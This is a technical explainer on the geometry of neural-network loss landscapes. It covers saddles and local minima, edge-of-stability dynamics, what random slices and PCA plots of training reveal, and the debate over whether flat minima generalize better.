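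Sergey Gavrilets, whom writers on neural networks sometimes credit with the saddle argument, made a different one. In the 1990s, *A dynamical theory of speciation on holey adaptive landscapes* described the emphasis on peaks and valleys as largely a reflection of the three-dimensional world we live in. Gavrilets's alternative is a landscape in which fit genotypes form connected ridges around "holes" of unfit ones, so that a population can travel far without crossing a valley. Plutynski, who sees this as an extension of Fisher's criticism, explains it with a grid whose squares are viable or not at random. On a square grid, a connected network of viable squares spans the grid once about 59 per cent are viable. For genotypes with 1,000 sites and two variants at each, such a network requires little more than one genotype in 1,000 to be viable.

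Østman and Adami (2013), in *Predicting evolution and visualizing high-dimensional fitness landscapes*, disputed that peaks disappear. In a standard model with interacting genes, the number of peaks grew exponentially with the number of genes. They also simulated a population that could reach a target either by two mutations through a valley or by four along a level ridge. Unless mutations were rare, the population usually went through the valley, so a population may not follow a ridge even when one exists. Real landscapes can also be easy to climb despite having many peaks, as in a study of an *E. coli* gene that Pahujani and Krug cite.

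Fisher's argument suits neural networks better than genes. *Universality classes of interaction structures for NK fitness landscapes* (2017) points out that the argument concerns smooth functions and ignores that genotypes are discrete. A network's weights vary continuously, so its loss has curvatures to count.

### Coin tosses and random matrices

In one dimension, a point with zero slope is ordinarily a minimum or a maximum. With n weights, such a point has n curvatures, and it is a minimum only if they are all positive. If each were positive with probability one half, independently of the others, the chance of a minimum would be 2⁻ⁿ. That would be about 10⁻³⁰ for 100 weights and effectively zero for any modern network.

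This calculation is wrong even for a completely random Hessian, because the eigenvalues of a random matrix are not independent. Take two weights, and let the Hessian have a and c on its diagonal and b in the other two places. Its eigenvalues are

(a + c)/2 ± √(((a − c)/2)² + b²)

The two eigenvalues are equal only if a equals c and b is zero, which almost never happens, so the square root nearly always keeps them apart. This effect, called eigenvalue repulsion, makes it less likely that both are positive. For the standard Gaussian random matrix, both are positive 15 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent if each sign were decided by a separate coin toss.

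With n eigenvalues there are about n²/2 pairs, and moving them all to the positive side squeezes nearly every pair closer together. In 2006 Dean and Majumdar calculated the result for large n:

probability that all n eigenvalues are positive ≈ exp(−0.27 n²)

For n = 100, this is about 10⁻¹¹⁹³, so the coin tosses greatly overestimate how often a minimum occurs in this model.

### Why height matters

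A larger mistake in both calculations is assuming that positive and negative curvatures are equally likely at every height. Bray and Dean (2007) studied smooth Gaussian random functions of many variables, in which the correlation between the values at two points depends only on the distance between them. Where such a function is far below its average, it tends to rise back towards the average in every direction, so all the curvatures shift upwards by the same amount, in proportion to how low the point is.

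Near average height, the curvatures form a semicircular distribution centred on zero, so half the directions lead down. At lower points, the semicircle shifts upward. When it has shifted by half its radius, 20 per cent of directions still lead down. At nine-tenths of the radius, 2 per cent do, and beyond a full radius, none do. Points that low are extremely rare, but gradient descent searches for low points. Similarly, Pahujani and Krug's fittest genotypes are often peaks because they are so fit.

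Bray and Dean's result implies that poor local minima are rare in high-dimensional functions, because a stationary point with high loss nearly always has some direction in which the loss decreases. It does not imply that these functions lack local minima.

Dauphin and colleagues (2014) looked for this pattern in small networks trained on shrunken MNIST and CIFAR-10 images. They searched numerically for points with zero gradient and plotted the loss at each one against the share of negative curvatures. The loss and the share rose together, as predicted. The distribution of curvatures also shifted as the loss changed, but it was not a semicircle because many curvatures were close to zero.

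They proposed a change to Newton's method, which divides the slope in each principal direction by the curvature there. Negative curvature reverses the sign of the step, so near a saddle the method climbs back towards it. Their version divides by the absolute value of the curvature instead.

Choromanska and colleagues (2015) related the loss of a network to a spin glass, a physicist's model of a disordered magnet. Most of the low-lying stationary points of a spin glass are in a narrow band just above the lowest value, and the number of local minima above the band falls exponentially with the size of the system. In the version where three weights multiply along each path through the network, the band reaches only about 1.5 per cent above the lowest value. Training that stopped at almost any local minimum would then do nearly as well as possible. *Evolution in the weak-mutation limit* applies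 results on the same kind of random function to biology and concludes that a population will probably end on a local peak that is not the highest. The two conclusions are compatible because there are many local optima and most are nearly as good as the best.

To model a network as a spin glass, Choromanska and colleagues assumed that inputs are independent Gaussian numbers and that each path through the network switches on or off at random, regardless of the input. They also fixed the length of the weight vector. In a real network, the input and the weights determine which paths are on, and the network's computation depends on this. In the same year, Choromanska, LeCun and Ben Arous acknowledged that some of these assumptions were unrealistic and posed removing them as an open problem.

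### Local minima that dimension does not remove

Frye and colleagues reported in 2020 that numerical methods for finding points of zero gradient often get stuck where the gradient is small but not zero. Some of the points plotted in earlier experiments may therefore not have been stationary points.

A poor local minimum is also easy to construct in a network of any width. In a network with one hidden layer of ReLU units, every hidden unit can have such a negative offset that it outputs zero for every training example. The network then produces the same output for all of them, and the best constant output is the average of the desired outputs. At that average, a small change to any hidden unit's weights leaves the unit at zero, and a small change to the constant output increases the loss. This is a local minimum with a very high loss, and adding more units of the same kind does not help. Nearly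 all its curvatures are exactly zero, a case that never arises in calculations that treat each curvature as a random positive or negative number.

Safran and Shamir (2018) found poor local minima that ordinary training reaches. They generated data with a small ReLU network and trained a second network of the same size to imitate it, so a perfect solution existed. For networks of 6 to 20 hidden units, they proved with computer assistance that the loss has local minima that are not perfect solutions. Gradient descent from standard random starting weights often ended in one, and did so more often as the networks grew, the opposite of what one would expect from the naive dimension argument. When the second network had one or two more units than it needed, training ended in poor minima much less often.

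Ding, Li and Sun proved in 2019 that adding units does not, in general, remove local minima that are worse than the best solution. Networks of any depth and width, with almost any nonlinear activation function, have such minima for some sets of desired outputs.

Saddles can also slow gradient descent. From a random start, it almost never converges to an ordinary saddle, as Lee and colleagues proved in 2016, but it may take a long time to leave one. In a direction with curvature −κ, each step multiplies the distance from the saddle by 1 + ηκ, where η is the step size. If ηκ is 0.01, a displacement of one millionth needs about 1,400 steps to grow to 1. Du and colleagues (2017) constructed a smooth function with a long series of saddles. While gradient descent escapes one saddle, its displacement along the next saddle's escape direction shrinks, so each escape takes longer than the last, and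 the total number of steps grows exponentially with the dimension.

Adding a little random noise to the steps prevents this. A random push in n dimensions has only about 1/√n of its length in any one escape direction, but the displacement grows exponentially, so making up for the smaller start takes only ln(√n)/(ηκ) extra steps. For GPT-3's 175 billion weights and the same ηκ of 0.01, that is about 1,300 steps. Training normally has some noise anyway, because it estimates each gradient from a small random batch of examples.

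### What is established about wide networks

A better explanation of why large networks train well relies on the number of weights but not on the signs of random curvatures. Suppose there are m training examples, each with one desired number as output. Let rᵢ be the network's error on example i and gᵢ the gradient of its output on that example with respect to the weights. For the squared error, up to a constant factor,

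∇L = r₁g₁ + r₂g₂ + … + r_m g_m

If the vectors gᵢ are linearly independent, which is possible once there are at least m weights, this sum is zero only when every error is zero. Any stationary point where they are independent therefore fits the training data perfectly. They are not independent in the network whose hidden units all output zero, because there all the gᵢ are the same.

Several groups proved in 2018 and 2019 that, in very wide networks, the gᵢ are independent at typical random starting weights and stay independent throughout training, because each weight barely moves. Gradient descent then reaches zero training loss. Petersen and Zech (2025), in *Mathematical theory of deep learning*, explain this theory by comparing the trained network with a model that is linear in the weights. The proofs required enormous widths. In an early theorem by Du and colleagues, the required width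 grew with the sixth power of the number of examples, which means more than 10²⁸ units for the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10. Practical networks are much narrower, and their weights move far enough to change what the units respond to.

Li, Ding and Sun proved a weaker property under milder conditions. For a broad class of networks with at least as many units in one layer as there are training examples, every starting point has a path towards the lowest loss along which the loss rises by no more than an arbitrarily small amount. The network with the silent units shows how this can be true even at a poor local minimum. One can set a silent unit's outgoing weight to zero, raise its offset until it responds to some examples, and then adjust the outgoing weight to reduce the loss. The first two changes don't change the loss, but gradient descent won't make them because the gradient there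 is zero.

Neither result covers large language models. GPT-3 was trained to predict about 300 billion tokens, far more than it has weights, so its gᵢ cannot all be independent. Poor local minima have seldom been observed to stop such models from improving, but no theorem yet explains why.

### The ball that should fly out of the bowl

The rolling ball is misleading even where there is only one dip. A real ball moves continuously, but gradient descent jumps. Consider a single weight w with the loss L(w) = ½κw², a bowl with curvature κ. The gradient is κw, so one step gives

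new w = w − ηκw = (1 − ηκ)w

With a step size η of 0.1 and a start at w = 1, four curvatures give four kinds of behaviour:

| Curvature κ | Factor per step | First steps | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 | Slides to the bottom |
| 15 | −0.5 | −0.5, 0.25, −0.125 | Jumps from side to side and settles |
| 20 | −1 | −1, 1, −1 | Jumps from side to side forever |
| 21 | −1.1 | −1.1, 1.21, −1.33 | Climbs out |

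In the last case, w is about 14,000 times as far from the bottom after 100 steps. It diverges whenever κ is above 2/η. With many weights, as *Edge of Stability Selectively Shapes Learning Across the Data Distribution* (2026) explains, each principal direction has its own factor of this kind, so one curvature above 2/η among billions is enough to make a quadratic loss diverge. The standard advice was therefore to keep the step size below 2 divided by the largest curvature, which researchers call the sharpness.

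Cohen and colleagues (2021) measured the sharpness while training on all the examples at every step. It rose to 2/η and then stayed at or slightly above that value. The loss began to fluctuate from step to step but kept falling over longer periods. When they reduced the step size partway through, the sharpness started rising again, towards the new, higher limit. They named this regime the edge of stability. According to *The Origin of Edge of Stability* (2026), they documented it for a range of architectures, datasets and loss functions. In these experiments the curvature along the path adjusted to the step size, whereas the standard advice treats curvature as fixed and fits the step size to it.

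### What the bowl leaves out

The one-dimensional bowl has the same curvature everywhere. In a network, the sharpness S varies from place to place, so it has a gradient ∇S of its own. Damian, Nichani and Lee used this in 2023 to explain why training doesn't diverge. In the notation of *SGD at the Edge of Stability* (2026), x is the displacement along the sharpest direction and y is the amount by which the sharpness exceeds 2/η. Keeping one more term in the expansion of the loss than the quadratic does gives, approximately,

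new x = −(1 + ηy)x

new y = y + η(α − ½βx²)

Here α is the rate at which ordinary descent increases the sharpness, and β is the squared length of ∇S. While y is negative, the oscillation in x shrinks and the α term raises the sharpness. Once y is positive, the oscillation grows, as in the last row of the table. When x² becomes large enough, the second equation makes the sharpness fall back below 2/η, the oscillation shrinks, and the cycle repeats.

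One can picture a valley whose walls get steeper further along. As the optimizer jumps between the walls, it gets pushed back towards the gentler part, because the loss at a given distance from the floor is lower there. The bowl drawing shows a cross-section of this valley and leaves out the direction along it.

*Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows* (2024) turns this mechanism into a smooth path through the middle of the oscillations. For one unstable direction, the path, or central flow, obeys

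dw/dt = −(∇L + ½σ²∇S)

where σ² is the average of x². The sharpness stays at 2/η only if σ² = 2α/β, which is also the value at which the two terms for y above cancel. Substituting it gives the rate at which the loss changes along the path:

dL/dt = −|∇L|²(1 − cos²ψ)

where ψ is the angle between ∇L and ∇S. This is never positive. The oscillations cancel only the part of the descent that would increase the sharpness, and the loss goes on falling in all the other directions. The measured loss is higher than the loss on the central path by about σ²/η, because the network is always some way up one wall or the other. In experiments, central flows predicted the long-term course of training accurately for a variety of networks.

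This account averages out the individual jumps. *Edge Flow* (2026) proposes another continuous-time model of gradient descent at the edge of stability. *The Origin of Edge of Stability* raises the more basic objection that self-stabilization explains why the sharpness stays near 2/η once it is there, but not why training gets there from an arbitrary start. Its own explanation begins with the "edge coupling", a function of two successive settings of the weights. The stationarity condition of this function reproduces the gradient descent step. In November 2026, *Unifying Central Flow, Rod Flow, and the Edge Coupling* set out to connect these approaches.

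The value 2/η applies to plain gradient descent on the full training set. Adam, the most common optimizer for language models, rescales each weight's step. Cohen and colleagues later found that when the loss is rescaled to match, its sharpness settles near 38/η at Adam's usual momentum setting. *A Journey to the Edge of Stability* (2026) expresses the change for different optimizers as a correction term, and cites experiments in which the network's width, its starting weights and the gradual increase of the step size early in training also affected whether the sharpness rose or fell. With small random batches, the sharpness of the full loss usually settles below 2/η. Andreyev and Beneventano found that the average curvature of each batch's loss along that batch's own gradient reaches 2/η instead.

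## What a slice of the loss landscape shows

Researchers also plot the loss of real networks along a line or across a plane in parameter space. Some of these plots show a smooth bowl with the trained network at the bottom, and others show jagged peaks and valleys. Because the full space has millions of dimensions, a saddle can look like a bowl when the slice misses the directions in which the loss decreases.

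### Straight lines from start to finish

Goodfellow, Vinyals and Saxe (2014), in *Qualitatively Characterizing Neural Network Optimization Problems*, used the simplest kind of slice. They took a network's random starting weights and its weights after training, and computed the loss at points on the straight line between them:

w(α) = (1 − α) w_start + α w_end, with α running from 0 to 1

They tried this with seven kinds of model, and in most of them the loss fell smoothly all the way. One had a low hump near the start, and another had a poor local minimum on the line, which training had gone around. They concluded that training succeeds because "these tasks are relatively easy to optimize", but cautioned that they had looked only at networks known to perform well.

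If the loss falls steadily along the straight line from a network's initial parameters to its trained ones, a downhill path between them exists. But plotting the loss along that line requires the trained parameters, and training takes a different path to reach them.

*Analyzing Monotonic Linear Interpolation in Neural Network Loss Landscapes* (Lucas, Bae et al., 2021) examined when the loss falls steadily along the straight line from a network's initial weights to its trained weights. It usually did for networks trained with stochastic gradient descent, which uses small random batches of data, but often did not for networks trained with Adam. Large step sizes could also produce humps in the loss, as could batch normalization, which rescales a network's activations during training. Networks with humps still trained without much difficulty. When the loss fell steadily from a network's own starting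 point, it also fell steadily from random points that the training run had never visited.

Lucas and colleagues proved a condition that explains many of the cases where the loss falls all along the line. If the trained network fits its data exactly, and the direction in which its outputs on the training examples move turns through less than 90 degrees in total as α goes from 0 to 1, the squared error falls all the way. The remaining path to the correct outputs is the sum of all the later movements, and each of these is at less than 90 degrees to the current one, so every movement brings the outputs closer to the correct ones. The loss therefore falls along the line if the outputs change in a fairly consistent direction, whatever the landscape is like elsewhere. According to *Plateau in Monotonic Linear Interpolation* (2022), though, researchers can formally bound the turning only for very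 wide networks, whose weights barely move.

Vlaar and Frankle (2021), in *What Can Linear Interpolation of Neural Network Loss Landscapes Tell Us?*, tested whether the shape of the line has anything to do with how well training works, which they measured by accuracy on test images. They changed one aspect of training at a time, mostly for an 18-layer image classifier. Often the loss fell steadily along the line, or stayed on a plateau near its starting level until close to the end. Either shape could go with better or worse accuracy:

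| Change to training | Loss along the line | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Start from weights trained on another image collection | Falls steadily | Better |
| Remove batch normalization | Falls steadily | Worse |
| Keep the step size fixed at 0.01 | Plateau | Better |
| Strengthen weight decay, a penalty on large weights | Plateau | Worse |

In another experiment, the classifier was trained without weight decay, and in some runs the loss along the line had a hump. Restarting from the top of the hump, where the loss was higher than at the original random start, led to faster training and a more accurate final network. Training can go around a hump in a space with millions of dimensions, even though the hump seems to block the way to lower loss on a plot with one horizontal axis.

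### Random planes

*Visualizing the Loss Landscape of Neural Nets* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2017) contains the best-known landscape pictures. They plot the loss L(w + αη + βδ) around a trained network's weights w, in two random directions, η and δ.

Random directions need some adjustment before anyone can compare two networks. In a ReLU network, one can multiply the weights of one layer by 10 and divide those of the next by 10 without changing any output. A random step of a given size then hardly disturbs the first layer but greatly disturbs the second, so the plot changes although the network computes the same function. To prevent this, Li and colleagues introduced filter normalization. A filter is, roughly, the group of weights that feeds one unit. They rescale each filter's part d of the random direction to the length of the corresponding filter f in the network:

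new d = d × |f|/|d|

They used this method to compare image classifiers of different depths. A plain 20-layer network had a landscape that looked nearly convex, meaning it curved upwards in every direction. At 56 and 110 layers, the landscape became what they call chaotic, with steep slopes that often did not lead towards the trained network. When they added skip connections, which carry a layer's input past it and add it to a later result, even the 110-layer landscape looked smooth. Widening the layers also removed the chaos. Li and colleagues suggested that a random starting point usually lies in the smooth region if that region is large, and in the chaotic region otherwise. They could not train a 156-layer network without skip connections.

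Any bump in a slice is also in the full landscape, but Li and colleagues pointed out that a plane can look convex when the landscape is not. They therefore computed the most negative and the largest curvature of the full Hessian at every point of their plots. Negative curvatures were large where the plots looked chaotic and relatively small where they looked convex. For one network, they stayed below 1 per cent of the largest positive curvature over a wide area. This check supports the plots with evidence from outside the plane, but it cannot show that the centre of a smooth plot is a minimum, because even one very small negative curvature would make it a saddle.

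### How a bowl can hide a saddle

Böttcher and Wheeler worked out what a random plane shows at a point where the gradient is zero. Let κ₁, …, κ_N be the curvatures there, and let the components η₁, …, η_N of the first direction be independent standard normal numbers. The curvature along η is

κ₁η₁² + κ₂η₂² + … + κ_Nη_N²

Each squared component averages 1, so the expected curvature is κ₁ + … + κ_N, the trace of the Hessian. The same is true of the second direction, δ. The plane has its own two-by-two Hessian, whose remaining entry is κ₁η₁δ₁ + … + κ_Nη_Nδ_N, and this averages zero because its terms are as often negative as positive. The expected Hessian of a random plane is therefore

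| | η | δ |
|---|---|---|
| **η** | trace | 0 |
| **δ** | 0 | trace |

If the trace is positive, the slice looks like a round bowl, even when many of the curvatures κ are negative. With filter normalization, the sum is weighted, and filters with larger norms count for more.

The case of a single downward direction shows how much the dimension matters. Suppose one curvature is −1 and the other N − 1 are all +1. A plane then looks like a saddle only if it contains a direction within 45 degrees of the downward one, and the chance of this is

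1/2^((N−2)/2)

With three weights, 71 per cent of random planes show the saddle, so someone who looks at a few will almost certainly find it. With 1,000 weights, only about one plane in 10¹⁵⁰ shows it.

In Böttcher and Wheeler's example, the loss has a curvature of +1 along 1,000 principal directions and −1 along the other 800, so the point is a saddle. But the curvature along a random direction averages +200, the trace, with a standard deviation of √(2 × 1,800) = 60, so it is rarely negative. Only about 0.5 per cent of the 10,000 random planes they drew showed a saddle.

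A short calculation gives a similar figure. For N curvatures of size 1 whose sum is T, the two principal curvatures of the plane are approximately T + √N(h ± r). Here h is a standard normal number, and r is an independent positive number that exceeds any value x with probability exp(−x²/2). The plane shows a saddle when r is larger than |h + T/√N|. Averaging over h gives

chance of seeing the saddle ≈ exp(−T²/4N)/√2

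For T = 200 and N = 1,800, 0.3 per cent of planes would show the saddle. With ten times as many curvatures of each kind, fewer than one in 10²⁴ would. These figures use the 800 downward curvatures in the paper's loss function. The Hessian printed in the paper suggests 900, which would change the 0.3 per cent to 19 per cent.

When upward and downward curvatures are equal in number, T is zero and, by the formula, about 71 per cent of random planes show a saddle. But anyone who averaged the Hessians of many such planes would get zero and might conclude that the landscape was flat.

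They found the same effect in two trained image classifiers:

| Network | Weights | Most negative curvature | Largest curvature |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-56 | 855,770 | −16.4 | 5,007.9 |
| DenseNet-121 | 6,956,298 | −109.1 | 1,937.5 |

Both networks appeared to sit at a minimum on random planes, but the plane through the directions of largest and most negative curvature showed that both sat on a saddle. For ResNet-56, the most negative curvature was only 0.3 per cent of the largest in magnitude, which would count as almost convex in Li and colleagues' comparison. For DenseNet-121, it was nearly 6 per cent, and a short move along the downward direction cut the training loss to less than a tenth. However, the loss on test images was large at that point, so the move did not produce a better classifier.

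The second kind of plane shows the two most extreme directions out of hundreds of thousands or millions, so it is not a typical view of the landscape either. It is useful for finding out whether a point is a saddle, but not for estimating how an average small change to the weights would affect the loss.

### The path of training and the path of a random walk

Many landscape pictures also show the route of training as a line of dots on the surface. The networks along this route lie off the plane of the slice, so the plot projects each one onto the nearest point in the plane. *Visualization and Analysis of the Loss Landscape in Graph Neural Networks* (2025) notes that the true loss of such a network may differ from the height of the surface at its dot.

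Random planes are useless for plotting a training path because they are nearly perpendicular to it and capture almost none of its movement. Li and colleagues instead applied PCA to the weights saved during training and plotted the path on the first two principal components, which accounted for between 40 and 90 per cent of the variation. They concluded that training paths lie in an extremely low-dimensional space, and attributed this to the large, nearly convex regions in their landscape pictures.

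Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, showed that a path with no preferred direction gives much the same result. In a walk of n random steps of length 1, in a space with far more than n dimensions, the steps are nearly perpendicular to one another. By the Pythagorean theorem, the squared distance between the positions after s and t steps is therefore about |t − s|. These distances are about the same for every such walk, and they determine the PCA plot apart from reflections, so one can predict the plot without knowing which steps the walk takes.

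Since each step shifts all later positions, slow swings build up over the walk while fast ones largely cancel. The position along the k-th principal component after t steps turns out to be proportional to

(1/k) cos(πkt/n)

The variance of the k-th component is proportional to 1/k². The sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … equals π²/6, so the k-th component's share of the total variance is

6/(π²k²)

A random walk that enters a new dimension at every step has about 61 per cent of its variance in the first principal component and 15 per cent in the second, so 76 per cent of its movement appears to lie in a plane. Finding 40 to 90 per cent of a training path's variance in two components is therefore weak evidence that training is low-dimensional.

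The formula also explains why these plots look smooth. Plotting the second component against the first gives the familiar parabola, because cos 2θ = 2cos²θ − 1. Other pairs give Lissajous curves, the loops traced by a point that oscillates at different rates horizontally and vertically. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein simulated 1,000 steps in 10,000 dimensions, and the results matched the formula very closely.

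Goodfellow, Vinyals and Saxe had noticed a similar effect. They plotted training's progress along the straight line from start to end against its distance from that line, and found that random walks in many dimensions also gave a simple shape. For a long walk this shape is a semicircle, because at any point on the walk the line to the start is nearly perpendicular to the line to the end.

Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein then recorded the weights of ResNet-50, an image classifier with about 25 million weights, at different stages of training. The plots from the middle of training strongly resembled those of a random walk. The first principal component accounted for more of the variance than in a pure random walk, particularly at the end of training, which suggests that the network also moved steadily in one direction. The smoothness of the curve is not evidence of this movement, because a random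 walk also produces a smooth curve.

They also studied a random walk inside a bowl, which is closer to training with noisy gradients. In a two-dimensional drawing, a ball shaken at the bottom of a bowl keeps passing close to the lowest point. Suppose that each step first removes a fraction a of the distance to the bottom and then adds a random step of length 1. In high dimensions, the random step is nearly perpendicular to the ball's position, so the squared distance D settles where

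D = (1 − a)²D + 1

which makes the distance 1/√(a(2 − a)). For a = 0.01, the ball stays about 7 step lengths from the bottom and practically never gets closer. If the bowl is steeper in some directions than in others, the ball takes longest to settle in the flattest ones, and these come to dominate the PCA plot. The steep directions, in which a small error raises the loss most, hardly appear in it.

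### What slices are good for

A slice can show that a landscape has a hump, a saddle or a downhill route, and random slices can also be used to measure averages. Böttcher and Wheeler fitted parabolas to the loss along random lines and averaged their curvatures. In a test with 800 curvatures of +1 and 200 of −1, the average approached 600, the correct trace of the Hessian. This method does not require computing the Hessian itself.

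Random slices also contain a little information about how well a network will do on new data. In *Exploring the Geometry and Topology of Neural Network Loss Landscapes*, Horoi, Huang and colleagues (2021) trained 108 image classifiers, sorted them into five classes by test loss, and tried to predict each network's class from the training loss and accuracy at 640 points around it. When the points lay on a grid spanned by three random directions, 30 per cent of the predictions were right, compared with 20 per cent for guessing. The share of correct predictions rose to 39 per cent when the points were instead recorded along short training runs that began after the network was pushed away from its solution in a random direction.

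Researchers still read more into random planes than a slice can show. *Decoupled Generative Modeling for Human-Object Interaction Synthesis* (2025) uses two random directions to judge whether a model's solution lies in a "smooth basin" or among narrower valleys. *Visualizing Critic Match Loss Landscapes for Interpretation of Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares a PCA plane with a random one for a network that helps control a spacecraft. The surface on the random plane was a shallow arch instead of a well-defined basin, though the paper maintains that its interpretation of the algorithm does not depend on the choice of plane.

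Rowan and Murphy-Blanchard (2026), in *Visualizing the Loss Landscapes of Physics-Informed Neural Networks*, studied small networks that learn to satisfy an equation from physics. The loss measured either the energy of the physical system or how badly the network violated the equation. Most of the Hessian's eigenvalues were near zero and a few were large, so the loss curved much more in some directions than in others. On random planes around the solutions, however, the loss looked smooth, convex and well-conditioned, meaning that it curved about equally in all directions. Random planes often hide such differences in curvature. For example, if 10 out of 480 curvatures are equal and nonzero and the rest are zero, the larger curvature is less than 2.2 times the smaller one on half of all random planes.

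The planes also did not show the local minima farther from the solution. In the harder of two problems, a twisted elastic disc, plain gradient descent on the energy got stuck in such minima, although the region around the solution looked convex. Rowan and Murphy-Blanchard qualify their conclusion with "at least in random planes".

Some of their other results are more informative. The first two principal components of the training paths held at least 92 per cent of the variance, compared with the 76 per cent expected of a random walk. A steady drift could account for that, but they also restricted training to 10 random directions in the simpler problem's 480-dimensional parameter space, and it still reached the same final loss, which is direct evidence that the problem needs few dimensions. They also used slices to reveal noise. When they estimated each loss from 100 random points, redrawn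 for every evaluation, the energy landscape looked like static, while the other loss kept its bowl shape. The quantity averaged in the energy loss had 100,000 times the variance of the one averaged in the other loss.

*Landscaper* (2026) goes beyond two dimensions by sampling the loss along up to about five Hessian directions at once. It summarises the result with diagrams of how separate low-loss regions join as the loss threshold rises. The number of loss evaluations grows exponentially with the number of directions, so a five-dimensional grid with 20 points per direction requires 3.2 million.

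## Flat, sharp and wide minima

Where a slice of the loss does show a bowl, people often take its width as a sign of quality. The usual drawing shows the training loss as a curve with two equally deep valleys, one wide and one narrow. A second curve, the loss on new data, is shifted slightly to one side. At the bottom of the wide valley the two curves nearly coincide, but at the bottom of the narrow one the loss on new data is much higher. The drawing suggests that a network in a wide valley will generalize better, meaning it will do better on inputs outside its training data.

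### Why a wide valley might be better

If new data shift the whole loss curve sideways by s, the loss at the trained weights rises by ½κs², where κ is the curvature at the minimum. The same shift therefore raises the loss more at a sharp minimum than at a flat one. With N weights, the rise is the sum of N such terms, one for each principal direction. A one-dimensional drawing cannot show that a minimum may be very sharp in directions where new data hardly shift it.

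Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber gave a different argument in *Flat Minima* (1997), which defines a flat minimum as a large connected region of parameter space with nearly constant error. Suppose each weight lies between 0 and 1, and weight i can vary over a range rᵢ without raising the error. Specifying it then takes only about log₂(1/rᵢ) bits, because further digits make no difference. For all the weights together, this comes to

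log₂(1/r₁) + … + log₂(1/r_N) = log₂(1/(r₁ × r₂ × … × r_N))

A network with a short description is simple, and simple models that fit their data tend to generalize. The product of the ranges is the volume of a box, so this argument is about volume, while the drawing shows width along only one axis. According to *Sharpness-Aware Hybrid Model Learning for Architecture-Agnostic Parameter Estimation* (2026), Hochreiter and Schmidhuber already argued that flatness alone does not ensure a short description and a minimum should be equally flat for each parameter.

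Keskar, Nocedal and colleagues (2016), in *On Large-Batch Training for Deep Learning*, revived the idea with experiments on six networks. They trained each with batches of 256 examples and again with batches of a tenth of the training data. Both versions fitted the training data about equally well, but the large-batch networks were up to 5 percentage points less accurate on test data. To measure sharpness, they searched a small box around the trained weights for the highest loss. The rise in loss was 9 to 220 times as large for the large-batch networks. For these networks, the loss rose steeply only in a small subspace, for example 5 per cent of the dimensions, and was relatively flat in most other directions.

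The batch size may not have caused the difference in accuracy. *Train longer, generalize better* (2017) notes that small-batch training also moves the weights farther from their starting point. *Large-Scale Deep Learning Optimizations* (2021), a survey, cites experiments in which the difference disappeared when researchers adjusted the number of weight updates.

### One function, any curvature

A network with two positive weights, u and v, is enough to show a problem with measuring sharpness by curvature. It computes v × ReLU(ux). If the only training example has input 1 and desired output 1, the loss is

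L(u, v) = ½(uv − 1)²

Every pair with uv = 1 is a minimum, and all these pairs compute the same function. At each of them, the curvature is zero along the curve of minima and u² + v² across it. At u = v = 1, the curvature across the curve is 2. Multiplying u by 100 and dividing v by 100 raises it to about 10,000.

In *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*, Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017) proved that for any ReLU network that generalizes well, there is another that computes the same function and is as sharp as one likes. Multiplying one layer's weights by a positive number *a* and dividing the next layer's by *a* leaves the function unchanged, but divides the curvatures within the first layer by *a*² and multiplies those within the second by *a*². In deeper networks, the same method can sharpen many directions at once.

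Measuring the volume of the low-loss region instead of its curvature does not solve the problem. In the example, the pairs with uv within δ of 1 form a strip that gets thinner as u grows, but each doubling of u adds the same area, 2δ ln 2, so the total area is infinite. Dinh and colleagues prove that the low-loss region around every minimum of a one-hidden-layer ReLU network has infinite volume, unless one of the layers is entirely zero, so all such minima are equally flat by this measure.

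Dinh and colleagues accept that, among the minima ordinary training finds, the flatter ones have tended to generalize better. These minima have sharp copies that compute the same function, but training may not reach them. Dinh and colleagues object to explaining generalization by a quantity that depends on how the network is parameterized.

### Measures that ignore scale

Adaptive sharpness, which Kwon and colleagues proposed in 2021, measures how much the loss can rise when each weight changes in proportion to its size. In the two-weight network, changing u by a share p and v by a share q turns uv into uv(1 + p)(1 + q). At a minimum, the loss then becomes about ½(p + q)², whatever u and v are. Filter normalization applies the same idea to plots of the loss landscape.

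Another reply was that seeking flat minima can help in practice. Sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) moves the weights a short way in the direction that raises the loss fastest, computes the gradient there, and applies it to the original weights. It often makes image classifiers more accurate. *Efficiently Seeking Flat Minima for Better Generalization in Fine-Tuning Large Language Models* (2025) cites a large comparison from 2020 in which sharpness-based measures correlated with generalization better than any others tested.

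That comparison used convolutional networks and small images. *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2023) repeated the test with adaptive sharpness on larger and newer models. Among 56 vision transformers trained on ImageNet, whose test errors ranged from 21.8 to 37.2 per cent, the correlation between sharpness and error was near zero or negative. Among 72 versions of CLIP, a model that relates images to text, the flatter ones did consistently worse on unfamiliar kinds of images, such as sketches. For 50 copies of BERT that differed only in their random seeds, the correlation never exceeded 0.04.

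They then returned to CIFAR-10 and trained 200 convolutional networks with various settings. Flatter networks had lower test error among those trained with the same image alterations, but not across all 200. One reason is that sharpness depends on the training step size, η. Larger steps led to flatter networks, much as the largest curvature settles near 2/η at the edge of stability. Large steps can help a network trained from scratch, but they can harm a fine-tuned one by overwriting useful features it already had.

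Andriushchenko and colleagues also analysed a simple model whose output is a weighted sum of its inputs, where each coefficient βᵢ is the product of two trained weights. With suitable scaling, the average-case adaptive sharpness is |β₁| + |β₂| + …, and the worst-case sharpness is the largest |βᵢ|. Even in this model, which measure predicts generalization depends on the data. The sum is a good guide when the true answer depends on few inputs, and the largest |βᵢ| is a good guide when it depends about equally on many.

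In *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima*, Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis (2025) trained small networks to separate two circles and moved the circles closer together. Every network classified all test points correctly, but sharpness rose as the gap narrowed, on two measures designed to ignore the scale of the weights. A boundary through a narrow gap requires more precise weights. Networks that had learned random labels were much sharper still. Memorizing therefore produces sharp minima, but networks can also be sharp without it. In larger image classifiers, weight decay, training on altered images and SAM often made networks both sharper and more accurate.

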